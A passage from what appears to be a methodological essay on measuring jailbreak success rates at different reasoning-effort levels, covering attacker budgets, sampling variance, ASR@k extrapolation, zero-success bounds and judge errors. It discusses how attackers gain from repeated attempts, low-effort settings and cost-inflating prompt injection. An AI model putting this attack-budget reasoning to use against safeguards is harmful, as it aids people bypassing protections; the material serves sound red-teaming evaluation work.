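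But an attacker in this position can often choose the reasoning effort too. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its settings, and OpenAI lets its API customers pick from several effort levels. If low effort is both cheaper and easier to attack, attackers will pick it, and the 12% in the example will never apply to them. The high-effort figures matter when someone else fixes the setting, as a company might for a public chatbot.

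In that case the attacker often pays nothing extra when the model reasons for longer, because the chatbot is free or has a flat monthly fee. If the service limits the number of messages, the right comparison is at an equal number of attempts, where high effort reduces the attacker's chance of success from 87% to 63%. The company pays for the extra reasoning on every ordinary request as well as on attacks.

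In a prompt injection, the attacker plants the text and somebody else runs the model. The number of attempts depends on how often an agent reads the planted text, and the agent's owner pays for the reasoning. Extra tokens therefore do not deter the attacker, and may even be the goal. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) both study attacks that aim to run up the victim's costs.

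Rate limits can produce a result between those of the two simpler comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company limits both requests and tokens over a given period, and customers must stop when they reach either limit. If a service allows 100 requests and 500,000 tokens a day, and counts reasoning towards the token limit, an attacker gets 100 low-effort attempts a day at 1,000 tokens each, or 62 high-effort attempts at 8,000 tokens each. With the success probabilities from the example, the chance of at least one success in a day is 87% at low effort and 46% at high effort.

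If the provider notices failed attempts, tokens matter even less. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the provider blocks the attacker for good. With success probability p per attempt and risk d of a block after each failure, the chance of succeeding before a block is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This comes to 29% at low effort and 17% at high effort. The formula does not include the price of an attempt, so having more money helps an attacker only if it can buy new accounts.

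### Reporting both axes

Since the right comparison depends on the attacker, a study of reasoning effort should plot success against both attempts and tokens. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks, partly does this by plotting each attack's ASR against its average tokens per query. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out token use and price.

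Plotting both takes little extra work. The evaluator needs a log of every attempt, with the judge's verdict and the number of tokens the model wrote. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, even though it withholds the reasoning. If the evaluator lists tokens for the target and the attacker's model separately, readers can apply their own prices and leave out costs that their attacker would not bear.

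If high effort has a lower success rate for every number of attempts, and each attempt uses more tokens, then it also has a lower rate for every number of tokens, because the same number of tokens allows fewer attempts. High effort can also look better only on the token plot, which means that longer reasoning has made attacks use more tokens without making any given attempt less likely to work.

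## Chance variation and rare successes

Every point on a curve of success against attempts or tokens comes from a limited number of goals and responses, so a second run of the same test would give a slightly different curve. Results vary by chance because the evaluator could have chosen easier or harder goals, and because the model could have responded differently to the same goals.

Responses to the same prompt vary even at a temperature of zero, when one would expect them to be identical. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts with different random seeds and compared the models' decisions to refuse or comply. The decisions flipped 19.4% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% of the time at zero. A test with one response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100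 responses to each prompt and found failures that the first few responses had not revealed, even at a temperature of zero.

### The variance of an attack success rate

Suppose each of n goals has its own success probability p. The evaluator draws m responses per goal and reports the share of all responses that succeed, which estimates ASR@1. The variance of that share is

Var(ASR) = V/n + W/(n × m)

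V is the variance of p across goals. W is the average of p(1 − p), which is large when responses to a single goal are hard to predict. Miller (2024) derives this split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for tests of language models in general, treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger population. The standard error is the square root of the measured rate's variance. In a large sample, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

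More responses per goal shrink only the second term, whereas more goals shrink both. Suppose the true ASR@1 is 5% and differences between goals make up a third of V + W. The standard errors are then:

| Goals | Responses per goal | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

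A thousand responses give half the standard error when they cover 1,000 goals instead of 100. With 100 goals, increasing the responses per goal from ten to 100 barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited responses, it would stay near 1.3 points, because the evaluator still wouldn't know how well those 100 goals represent the rest.

Wang (2025) points out an exception in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Anyone who cares only about one specific list of questions can ignore V. A developer checking whether it has fixed 50 known failures can do this, but someone who says that high effort is safer cannot, because that claim covers goals beyond the list.

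Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W, unless the model will really run at that temperature, because doing so can increase V. In one of his examples, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a temperature of zero rounds each one to the nearer of the two. V then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. Miller also suggests removing W by reading the probability of the answer directly from the model instead of sampling, but this only works if the model does not write a chain of thought first, so for a reasoning model the evaluator has to draw more responses.

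### Counting goals, not responses

Responses to the same goal resemble each other, so an evaluator who has 1,000 responses to 100 goals must cluster the errors by goal. The simplest way is to average the responses to each goal and then compute the standard error from the 100 averages. In the example, treating the responses as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.7 points when the correct figure is 1.4.

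Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard formula for the size of the problem, called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same goal, and the design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. In the example, ρ is a third, so ten responses per goal give a design effect of 4. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so it doubles, which matches the table.

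Goals can also come in clusters, for example when a benchmark contains many paraphrases of one request. The evaluator then has to cluster the standard errors by family of goals. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test that asked many questions about each passage.

The unit matters even when reading a published count. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The share of prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the share of responses, because each flagged prompt could have had anywhere from one to five harmful responses.

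### Comparing two effort levels on the same goals

If the invented tester had used a separate set of 100 goals at each effort level, the two variances would add. The 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, and its 95% interval would run from 2.6 points worse at high effort to 10.6 points better.

Using the same goals at both levels usually narrows the interval. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by

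2 × Cov(p_low, p_high) / n

where the covariance measures how far a goal's success probability at low effort goes together with its probability at high effort. Goals that are hard to attack at one level are likely to be hard at the other, so much of the luck in choosing goals cancels out.

How much the pairing helps the invented tester depends on which goals succeeded. Suppose the four goals that succeeded at high effort had also succeeded at low effort. The two runs then disagree on four goals, all of which succeeded only at low effort. If effort made no difference, a split that one-sided would appear 12.5% of the time, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. If instead no goal succeeded at both levels, the runs disagree on twelve goals, split eight to four, and a split at least that uneven would appear 39% of the time, as before. The strength of the evidence can therefore differ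 even when the two success rates are the same, and readers can't judge it unless the tester publishes the results for each goal.

Neither result passes the usual 5% test. (Miller's formula for paired differences would put the first one at about 4%, just inside. But it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when only four goals differ, so an exact test is safer with counts this small.)

An evaluator can work out beforehand how many goals a comparison needs. With one response per goal and separate goals at each level, the number per level is

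n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall from 5% to 3%, the evaluator needs

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500 goals per level

Detecting a fall in success rate from 8% to 4% takes about 550 goals per level. With 100 per level, the hypothetical tester had about a 22% chance of detecting a true fall of that size. Lower rates require even larger samples, and Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520.

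Pairing and repeated responses work best together. Suppose again that a third of the variance comes from differences between goals, and that the success probabilities at the two levels have a correlation of 0.8. Detecting the fall from 5% to 3% then takes about 1,100 shared goals with one response per goal at each level, or about 210 with ten, by Miller's general formula. The second design uses almost twice as many responses, but it suits an evaluator who cannot find 1,100 good goals. With fewer than about 110 goals, no number of responses would be enough.

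Wang measured these gains on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, if the analysis is unpaired and uses one answer per problem. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct. Attack success may behave differently, particularly if a change in effort makes some goals easier to attack and others harder.

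### Estimating ASR@k from more than k responses

The obvious way to measure ASR@5 is to make five attempts at each goal and count the goals with at least one success. This is unbiased but noisy, and it makes no use of any further responses. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a better estimator for programs written by models, where the chance that at least one of k programs works has the same form as ASR@k. If the evaluator draws m responses to a goal, with m at least k, and c of them succeed, the estimate for that goal is

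1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no success. Averaging the estimates over the goals gives ASR@k, and their spread over the goals gives its standard error.

Suppose one of ten responses to a goal succeeds. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten, 126 leave out the success, so the estimate of ASR@5 for this goal is 50%. A common shortcut puts the observed 10% success rate into the formula for independent attempts and gets 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because underestimating the success rate raises the predicted chance of failure more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

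With 100 responses per goal, an evaluator can estimate the whole curve from ASR@1 to ASR@100. The points on the curve are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same success counts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer than k responses, so estimating ASR@1000 from 100 responses per goal requires an assumption about how success probabilities vary.

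### Three models with the same one-attempt rate

That variation can matter more than the average. Suppose three models all have an ASR@1 of exactly 1%. In the first, every goal succeeds on 1% of attempts. In the other two, the success probability varies between goals and follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of α/(α + β). For a given mean, smaller parameters give a wider spread. The second model has Beta(1, 99) and the third has Beta(0.1, 9.9). In the third, half of the goals have a success probability below about 0.006%, and a small number of much easier goals keep the mean at 1%.

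Under a Beta distribution, the share of goals that survive k independent attempts is a product of k fractions:

1 − ASR@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For the second model and 100 attempts, this is 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 198/199. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 99/199, so ASR@100 is about 50%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Success probability of the goals | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
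|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

An evaluator who draws one response per goal could not tell these models apart even with a million goals, because each response has the same 1% chance of success in all three. The variance is also the same for all three. When m is 1, it is (V + W)/n, and V + W always equals the mean multiplied by one minus the mean, however the success probabilities are spread. To learn anything about the spread, the evaluator has to draw at least two responses to some of the goals.

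Changing the reasoning effort could alter the spread in this way without affecting ASR@1, as changing the sampling temperature did for one model in the rerun by Chouldechova and colleagues.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 tries, about 42% in their hand count, does not estimate the chance that a single response succeeds. If every request were equally hard, 42% would imply a chance of about 0.5% per response, but a few easy requests and many nearly impossible ones could produce the same 42% with a very different average chance.

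### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Since attackers can automate their attempts, an evaluator may want to know the success rate at a budget that is too expensive to test. How the success rate grows beyond the tested budget depends on the hardest requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set. For any single request, the chance of having had no success shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. The average over all requests approached full success much more slowly, along a power law, because a few requests had tiny success probabilities and needed far more attempts than the others. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the budget,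 leaving no such group of very hard requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a method of prediction called SABER. The evaluator makes a modest number of attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large k, the product of fractions above simplifies to

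1 − ASR@k ≈ A × k^(−α)

where A is a constant that depends on α and β. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of surviving goals by 10^(−α). That is a tenth when α is 1, but about 0.79 when α is 0.1, so a small α means that the attacker's success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their own formula settles it.)

Their preferred version, the anchored estimator, avoids A by starting from a rate that the evaluator has measured:

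ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (m/k)^α

For the third model above, the approximation uses the 22% success rate at 100 attempts to estimate about 38% at 1,000 attempts, close to the exact 37%. For the second model, it gives 95% instead of the exact 91%, because it is accurate only when m and k are large compared with β, which is 99 there. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases.

They tested the method on the same 159 requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100. The anchored estimator was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, the shortcut that Chen and colleagues warn against. For example, when an attack that randomly alters letters was run against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the true rate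 was 92.6%, while the anchored estimator gave 89.4% and the baseline gave 77.2%. The baseline does badly because it assigns a success probability of zero to any request with no success in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request would also fail in all 1,000. The Beta model allows for some of those requests succeeding later, such as on the 300th attempt.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the Beta distribution being roughly right, and that distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. A Beta distribution also implies that every goal will eventually succeed, which is false if attacks on some goals never work. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of goals can never succeed, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed this kind of extension for its attack data, and a single Beta curve still could not represent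 the data because some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never did.

It is hard to tell from the data which of these models is right. A goal that can never succeed and one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will almost always look identical after 100 attempts, but an attacker with a huge budget could achieve only the second. Neither of Feng's targets was a reasoning model. If longer reasoning makes some goals unbreakable and leaves others as they were, a curve fitted without that possibility would overstate the danger at high effort.

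Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to the older practice of fitting a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes. This treats the points as independent although they all come from the same responses, and its predictions sometimes exceed 100%. Like Feng's group, they fit a Beta distribution to the counts of successes, but they use more of the attempts on goals where none has yet succeeded, because easy goals provide little information about success rates at large budgets.

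How to divide a fixed number of attempts depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For ASR@1 alone, it is best to make one attempt at each of as many goals as possible. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempts and found that about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals worked best for estimating α. If only 159 goals are available, they recommend including all of them and using the remaining attempts to try each goal more times.

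A developer may also worry about how many different prompts a model will receive, rather than about repeated attempts at one goal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt in a small test is to draw a harmful response, then extend the trend among the ten worst prompts to predict the worst one in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not 5% from 3%.

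### When no attack succeeds

If none of 100 goals succeeds, the measured ASR is 0% and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same problem, because resampling a list of failures only produces more failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a case in which the bootstrap interval was 0% to 0%, while the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

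An exact bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If each of n goals succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

If an attack succeeds on none of 100 goals, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%, by the rule of three. Kaur gives a bound of 0.57% for no successes on AdvBench's 520 goals. These bounds apply to a single attempt per goal. If every goal had a 0.57% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker with 100 tries per goal would succeed on about 44% of them.

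Repeated attempts at the same goals lower the upper bound on the success rate less than the same number of attempts at different goals would. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals and none succeeds. For those goals, the average chance of success per attempt is below about 0.03%. For goals in general, the bound is still about 3%, because attacks could succeed every time on up to 3% of the goals outside the test.

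Kaur asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n goals multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur calls the most that any one result of a test can shift the odds its evidential ceiling, with a separate ceiling for each direction. For a fixed benchmark, the result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean one, so this formula gives the ceiling on that side. The answer depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

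| | Harm rate of 1% or 0.5% | Harm rate of 0.1% or 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 520 goals give a clean result at the higher rate | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Shift in the odds towards the lower rate after a clean result on 520 goals | 13.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Goals needed for a tenfold shift | 458 | 4,602 |

After a clean result on 520 goals, a reader who began with even odds would give the 1% hypothesis a probability of about 7%, but would still give the 0.1% hypothesis about 44%. This result is therefore good evidence against a fairly common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. For a harm rate of 0.001%, shifting the odds even twofold would require about 139,000 goals, more than the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a practical limit.

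Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a harm rate of 1% and 520 goals, it is 1.4 times as strong. Both results point towards the lower rate here, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 on average, so the comparison does not show a clean result outweighing evidence of danger. At 0.1%, a single failure points towards the higher rate, and it shifts the odds slightly more than a clean result shifts them the other way.

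All of this assumes that the attack would have worked on an unsafe model. Kaur extends the formula to any attack by replacing the two harm rates with the attack's chance of success on an unsafe model and on an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed attack shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If they are 90% and 85%, it shifts them only 1.5-fold. To estimate the first chance, the evaluator needs a control model known to be unsafe. If no attack succeeds at high effort, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has shown that the same attack works on another model.

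### When attempts depend on each other

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that every attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, whatever happened earlier. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the next attempt breaks this assumption. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers from their method, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts of misuse also concern attackers who do not adapt.

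The estimator of ASR@k breaks down too. It treats any five of 100 responses as a possible five-attempt attack, but if the attacker was learning, the last five responses reflect 95 earlier lessons and the first five reflect none. A prediction from the early attempts can also be far too low, because the attacker may discover on attempt 150 something that works almost every time. (Attacks that search in this way raise further questions about defences, which go beyond the statistics.)

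For an adaptive attack, Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. To measure the campaign's success rate, the evaluator has to restart it several times, each time with a new attacker or random seed and no memory of the earlier runs. The variance formula then still holds, with m as the number of campaigns per goal.

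Starting again for each goal may not make the results independent if the attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next. A trick discovered on the tenth of 100 goals might then succeed on most of the remaining 90, and the results would reflect one lucky discovery. The whole run is then closer to a single observation than to 100, and an evaluator who wants to compare two effort levels needs several independent runs at each.

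## How errors by the judge change the rate

The formulas for chance variation assume that every verdict is correct, but judges make mistakes. Running more goals or attempts does not remove the resulting error, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new responses.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If the true rate with one attempt per goal is α, the judge correctly counts TPR × α of the goals and wrongly counts another FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues therefore write

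expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When few attacks succeed, even a low FPR matters, because the judge has many failed attacks to mislabel. Timm and colleagues compared the automated judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard with 600 human labels and found a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%. At these error rates, a true ASR of 8% gives an expected measured ASR of 8.2%, because the missed successes and false positives almost cancel out. A true ASR of 4% gives 5.3%, and a model that resists every attack gets 2.3%.

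Rearranging the formula gives expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, and solving for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models acting as judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. If they were equal, the verdicts would carry no information. The change in the measured rate equals the true change multiplied by the TPR minus the FPR. For FAR.AI's judge, that multiplier is 0.741, so a true fall of 4 points would look like a fall of about 3.

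The correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on responses like the ones in the test. Maple and colleagues found that the automated judges in the MLCommons benchmark missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If a judge beats guessing, the ASR measured with it should on average be at least its FPR, here 37.9%, but the benchmark's unsafe-response rate under attack was only 18.65%. With these figures, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −42%. The labelled responses used to measure the error rates were probably harder to judge than the average response.

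### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true ASR of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. This happens when the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second.

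Something similar appears in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. The judge Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% to 79% of the responses from four of the five models tested. Its FPR on those four was 0% for GPT-4.1-mini, 18% for a Gemini 2.5 model, 56% for Qwen3-8B and 60% for DeepSeek-7B. (The two highest figures probably rest on few responses, because people seem to have rated most of what those two models wrote as harmful.)

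Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed rule judged the responses. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### How errors build up over many attempts

Nguyen and colleagues point out that independent false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If the judge's false positive rate is 1%, a model that resists every attack appears broken on 63% of goals after 100 attempts. Keeping that share below 5% requires a false positive rate of about 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing that a judge is this accurate would take about 6,000 human-labelled failures with no false positives. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the judge has more chances to catch a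 success on the same goal.

A judge's errors are often not independent across attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of 150 cases as successes, while a model that followed written criteria counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses that they read from one target model, the target had merely translated the request back into English. A judge that consistently misreads one kind of answer, such as these translations, can be wrong on the first attempt, and further attempts then add little to the error.

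*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its ASRs for false positives and found that they often affected repeated sampling less than a single response. Most runs contained several harmful responses, so at least one flagged response was likely to be real. The risk of counting a false success is greatest when real successes are rare and the judge has flagged only one response out of many. A person can check those cases by hand with fairly little effort.

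### Two comparisons of judges with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether automated judges still judge accurately when the responses come from attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They counted a 3 (partial compliance) as harmful. They then compared four automated judges with the human labels on 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack.

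The judges did little better than chance. On responses to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the score required for a success did not solve the problem, because the judges gave similar scores to harmful and harmless responses. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy either, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

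These accuracy figures cover only the responses the researchers labelled, all of which another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose a model gives 900 plain refusals and 100 difficult responses, 50 of them harmful, and a judge guesses on the difficult ones. It is right 50% of the time on those but 95% of the time overall, with an FPR of only 2.6%. It flags 25 harmful and 25 harmless responses, so the measured ASR is 5%, which happens to equal the true rate even though half of the counted successes are harmless.

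The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of flagged responses that people rated as harmful (22% from its counts, but 78% from the percentages printed beside them), so it is unclear how often StrongREJECT was wrong. The labellers rated whether the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so a judge that checks for usable content could disagree with them without being wrong.

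A September 2026 comparison, Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gave much better results. Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with no refusals, and people rated 73 of them as successes. Five of the methods rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only the methods differed.

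The best method, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It was right on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. HarmBench's judge was right on 88.3% of the first set, far above its results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Much of that gap is probably due to how the responses were selected, because neither of Mu's sets consists only of responses that another judge had already labeled as successful attacks.

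A judge can have high overall accuracy and still count many failures as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second set, but about 35% of the responses it counted as successes were failures. Mu also cautions that each set comes from researchers who proposed one of the six methods, so results that hold on both sets, such as JADES ranking first, are more convincing.

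### When the error differs between effort levels

Longer reasoning may change how a model writes its answer as well as whether it complies. The answer could be longer or shorter, contain more warnings, or discuss the forbidden topic in general terms before declining. If the judge handles such answers differently, the ASR can fall without any change in the true rate. The invented tester's 8% and 4% could arise in either of these ways:

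| What differs between the levels | True rate at both levels | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false positives at low effort | 4% | TPR 80%, FPR 5% | TPR 80%, FPR 0.8% |
| More missed successes at high effort | 8% | TPR 90%, FPR 0.9% | TPR 40%, FPR 0.9% |

A change of about 4 points in the judge's false positive rate has the same effect as a change of 50 points in its true positive rate, because failed attacks are much more common than successful ones. A tester comparing two low attack success rates should therefore worry most about false positives.

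No published study appears to have measured a judge's error at several effort levels of one model, but there is indirect evidence from answer length. HarmBench reports that the measured ASR fell as the target model wrote more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless. One possible cause is that some studies show the judge only the beginning of each answer. *SafeStart* (2026) cut answers to 1,024 tokens for one judge and 512 for another, so neither judge received any harmful material that came later.

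Other evidence links errors to long answers but doesn't show that length causes them. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a grader's errors tended to occur in longer responses. But when language models sorted the 329 errors by main cause, they never attributed one to a harmful passage hidden in a long safe response, and more often blamed how the material was framed. *TRACE* found that most false positives on one dataset came from the longest fifth of safe responses. However, it tested detectors that check a response as the model writes it, so longer responses give them more chances to raise a false alarm. An ASR judge usually gives one verdict at the end. Length and harm are also linked in reasoning models, whose unsafe responses were longer than their safe ones in *SafeChain* (2025).

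A response's tone may affect judges more than its length. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If models apologize more at high effort, some judges could miss the harmful material that follows. MLCommons tries to prevent this by scoring separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. A response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it therefore still counts as unsafe.

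When gpt-oss produced no final answer, *SafeStart* gave the judge the model's whole output instead. This happened in 162 of 1,416 responses in one condition. If high effort causes more runs to reach a token limit, the judge will grade reasoning instead of a final answer more often at high effort than at low effort.

### Human labels at each effort level

Testers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of responses from each effort level, without knowing which level a response came from, and then estimating the judge's errors separately for each level. Measuring the errors once and applying them to both levels takes less labelling but is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this shortcut on two models' answers to biology questions, and the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. For one of the judges,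 TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The judges were marking answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. In simulations, Fiedler found that a large enough difference between the models made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

The tester can save labels by using the judge to sort the responses first. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 responses at one effort level, and people check all 60 and a random 200 of the other 940. If 35 of the 60 are real successes, and the 200 contain two that the judge missed, the estimated true rate is

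(35 + 940 × 2/200) / 1,000 ≈ 4.4%

This takes 260 labels per level, or 520 for two levels, and three times as many if three people label each response. Even then, if people find two missed successes in 200 unflagged responses, successes could make up anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6% of all unflagged responses. The true rate among the 1,000 could therefore lie between about 3.6% and 6.9%, a wide range when looking for a 4-point difference. Extra labels should go to the unflagged responses, because people have already checked every flagged one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate labels that narrows the confidence interval further.

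To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked only the flagged responses. This corrects for false positives but leaves missed successes uncounted. Missed successes are especially hard to measure at the safer level. Timm and colleagues labelled 100 random responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but attacks on these models rarely succeeded, so the sample provides little evidence of how often the judge missed a success.

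### Requests on which people disagree

Human labels can also be wrong. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts disagreed on 6.6% of 700 responses, which is more than the 4-point difference between the invented tester's two rates. Timm and colleagues had people relabel 84 disputed cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, and 18 labels were overturned. Rechecking only the disputed cases tends to make the judge look more accurate than it is, because it misses cases where the judge and the first labeller made the same mistake.

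Some disagreements come from carelessness, and a second look settles them. Others arise because reasonable people judge the same request differently, as with the ambiguous misuse requests in OpenAI's experiments. For these requests, a majority vote produces a label but hides how close the vote was. Leaving out difficult requests makes judging easier, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised its judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests they handled best. But the ASR then excludes the difficult requests, and longer reasoning might make the most difference on them.

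When labellers disagree about which responses count as successful attacks, a tester can keep every request and calculate the ASR twice at each effort level, first counting a response as a success if any labeller does, and then only if all of them do. If high effort has the lower rate both times, the disagreement does not affect the direction of the result. If the order changes, the comparison depends on how strictly the tester defines success, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not resolve it.

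## How reasoning length is set and recorded

Evaluators can vary a model's reasoning by choosing an effort level such as "low" or "high", switching reasoning on or off, setting a hard limit on tokens, or forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. These methods are not equivalent. With an effort level, the model still determines how long it reasons. Hard limits can cut that reasoning short and forced continuation extends it, so the model may behave differently from one that stopped at the same length on its own.

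### Effort levels, off switches and hard limits

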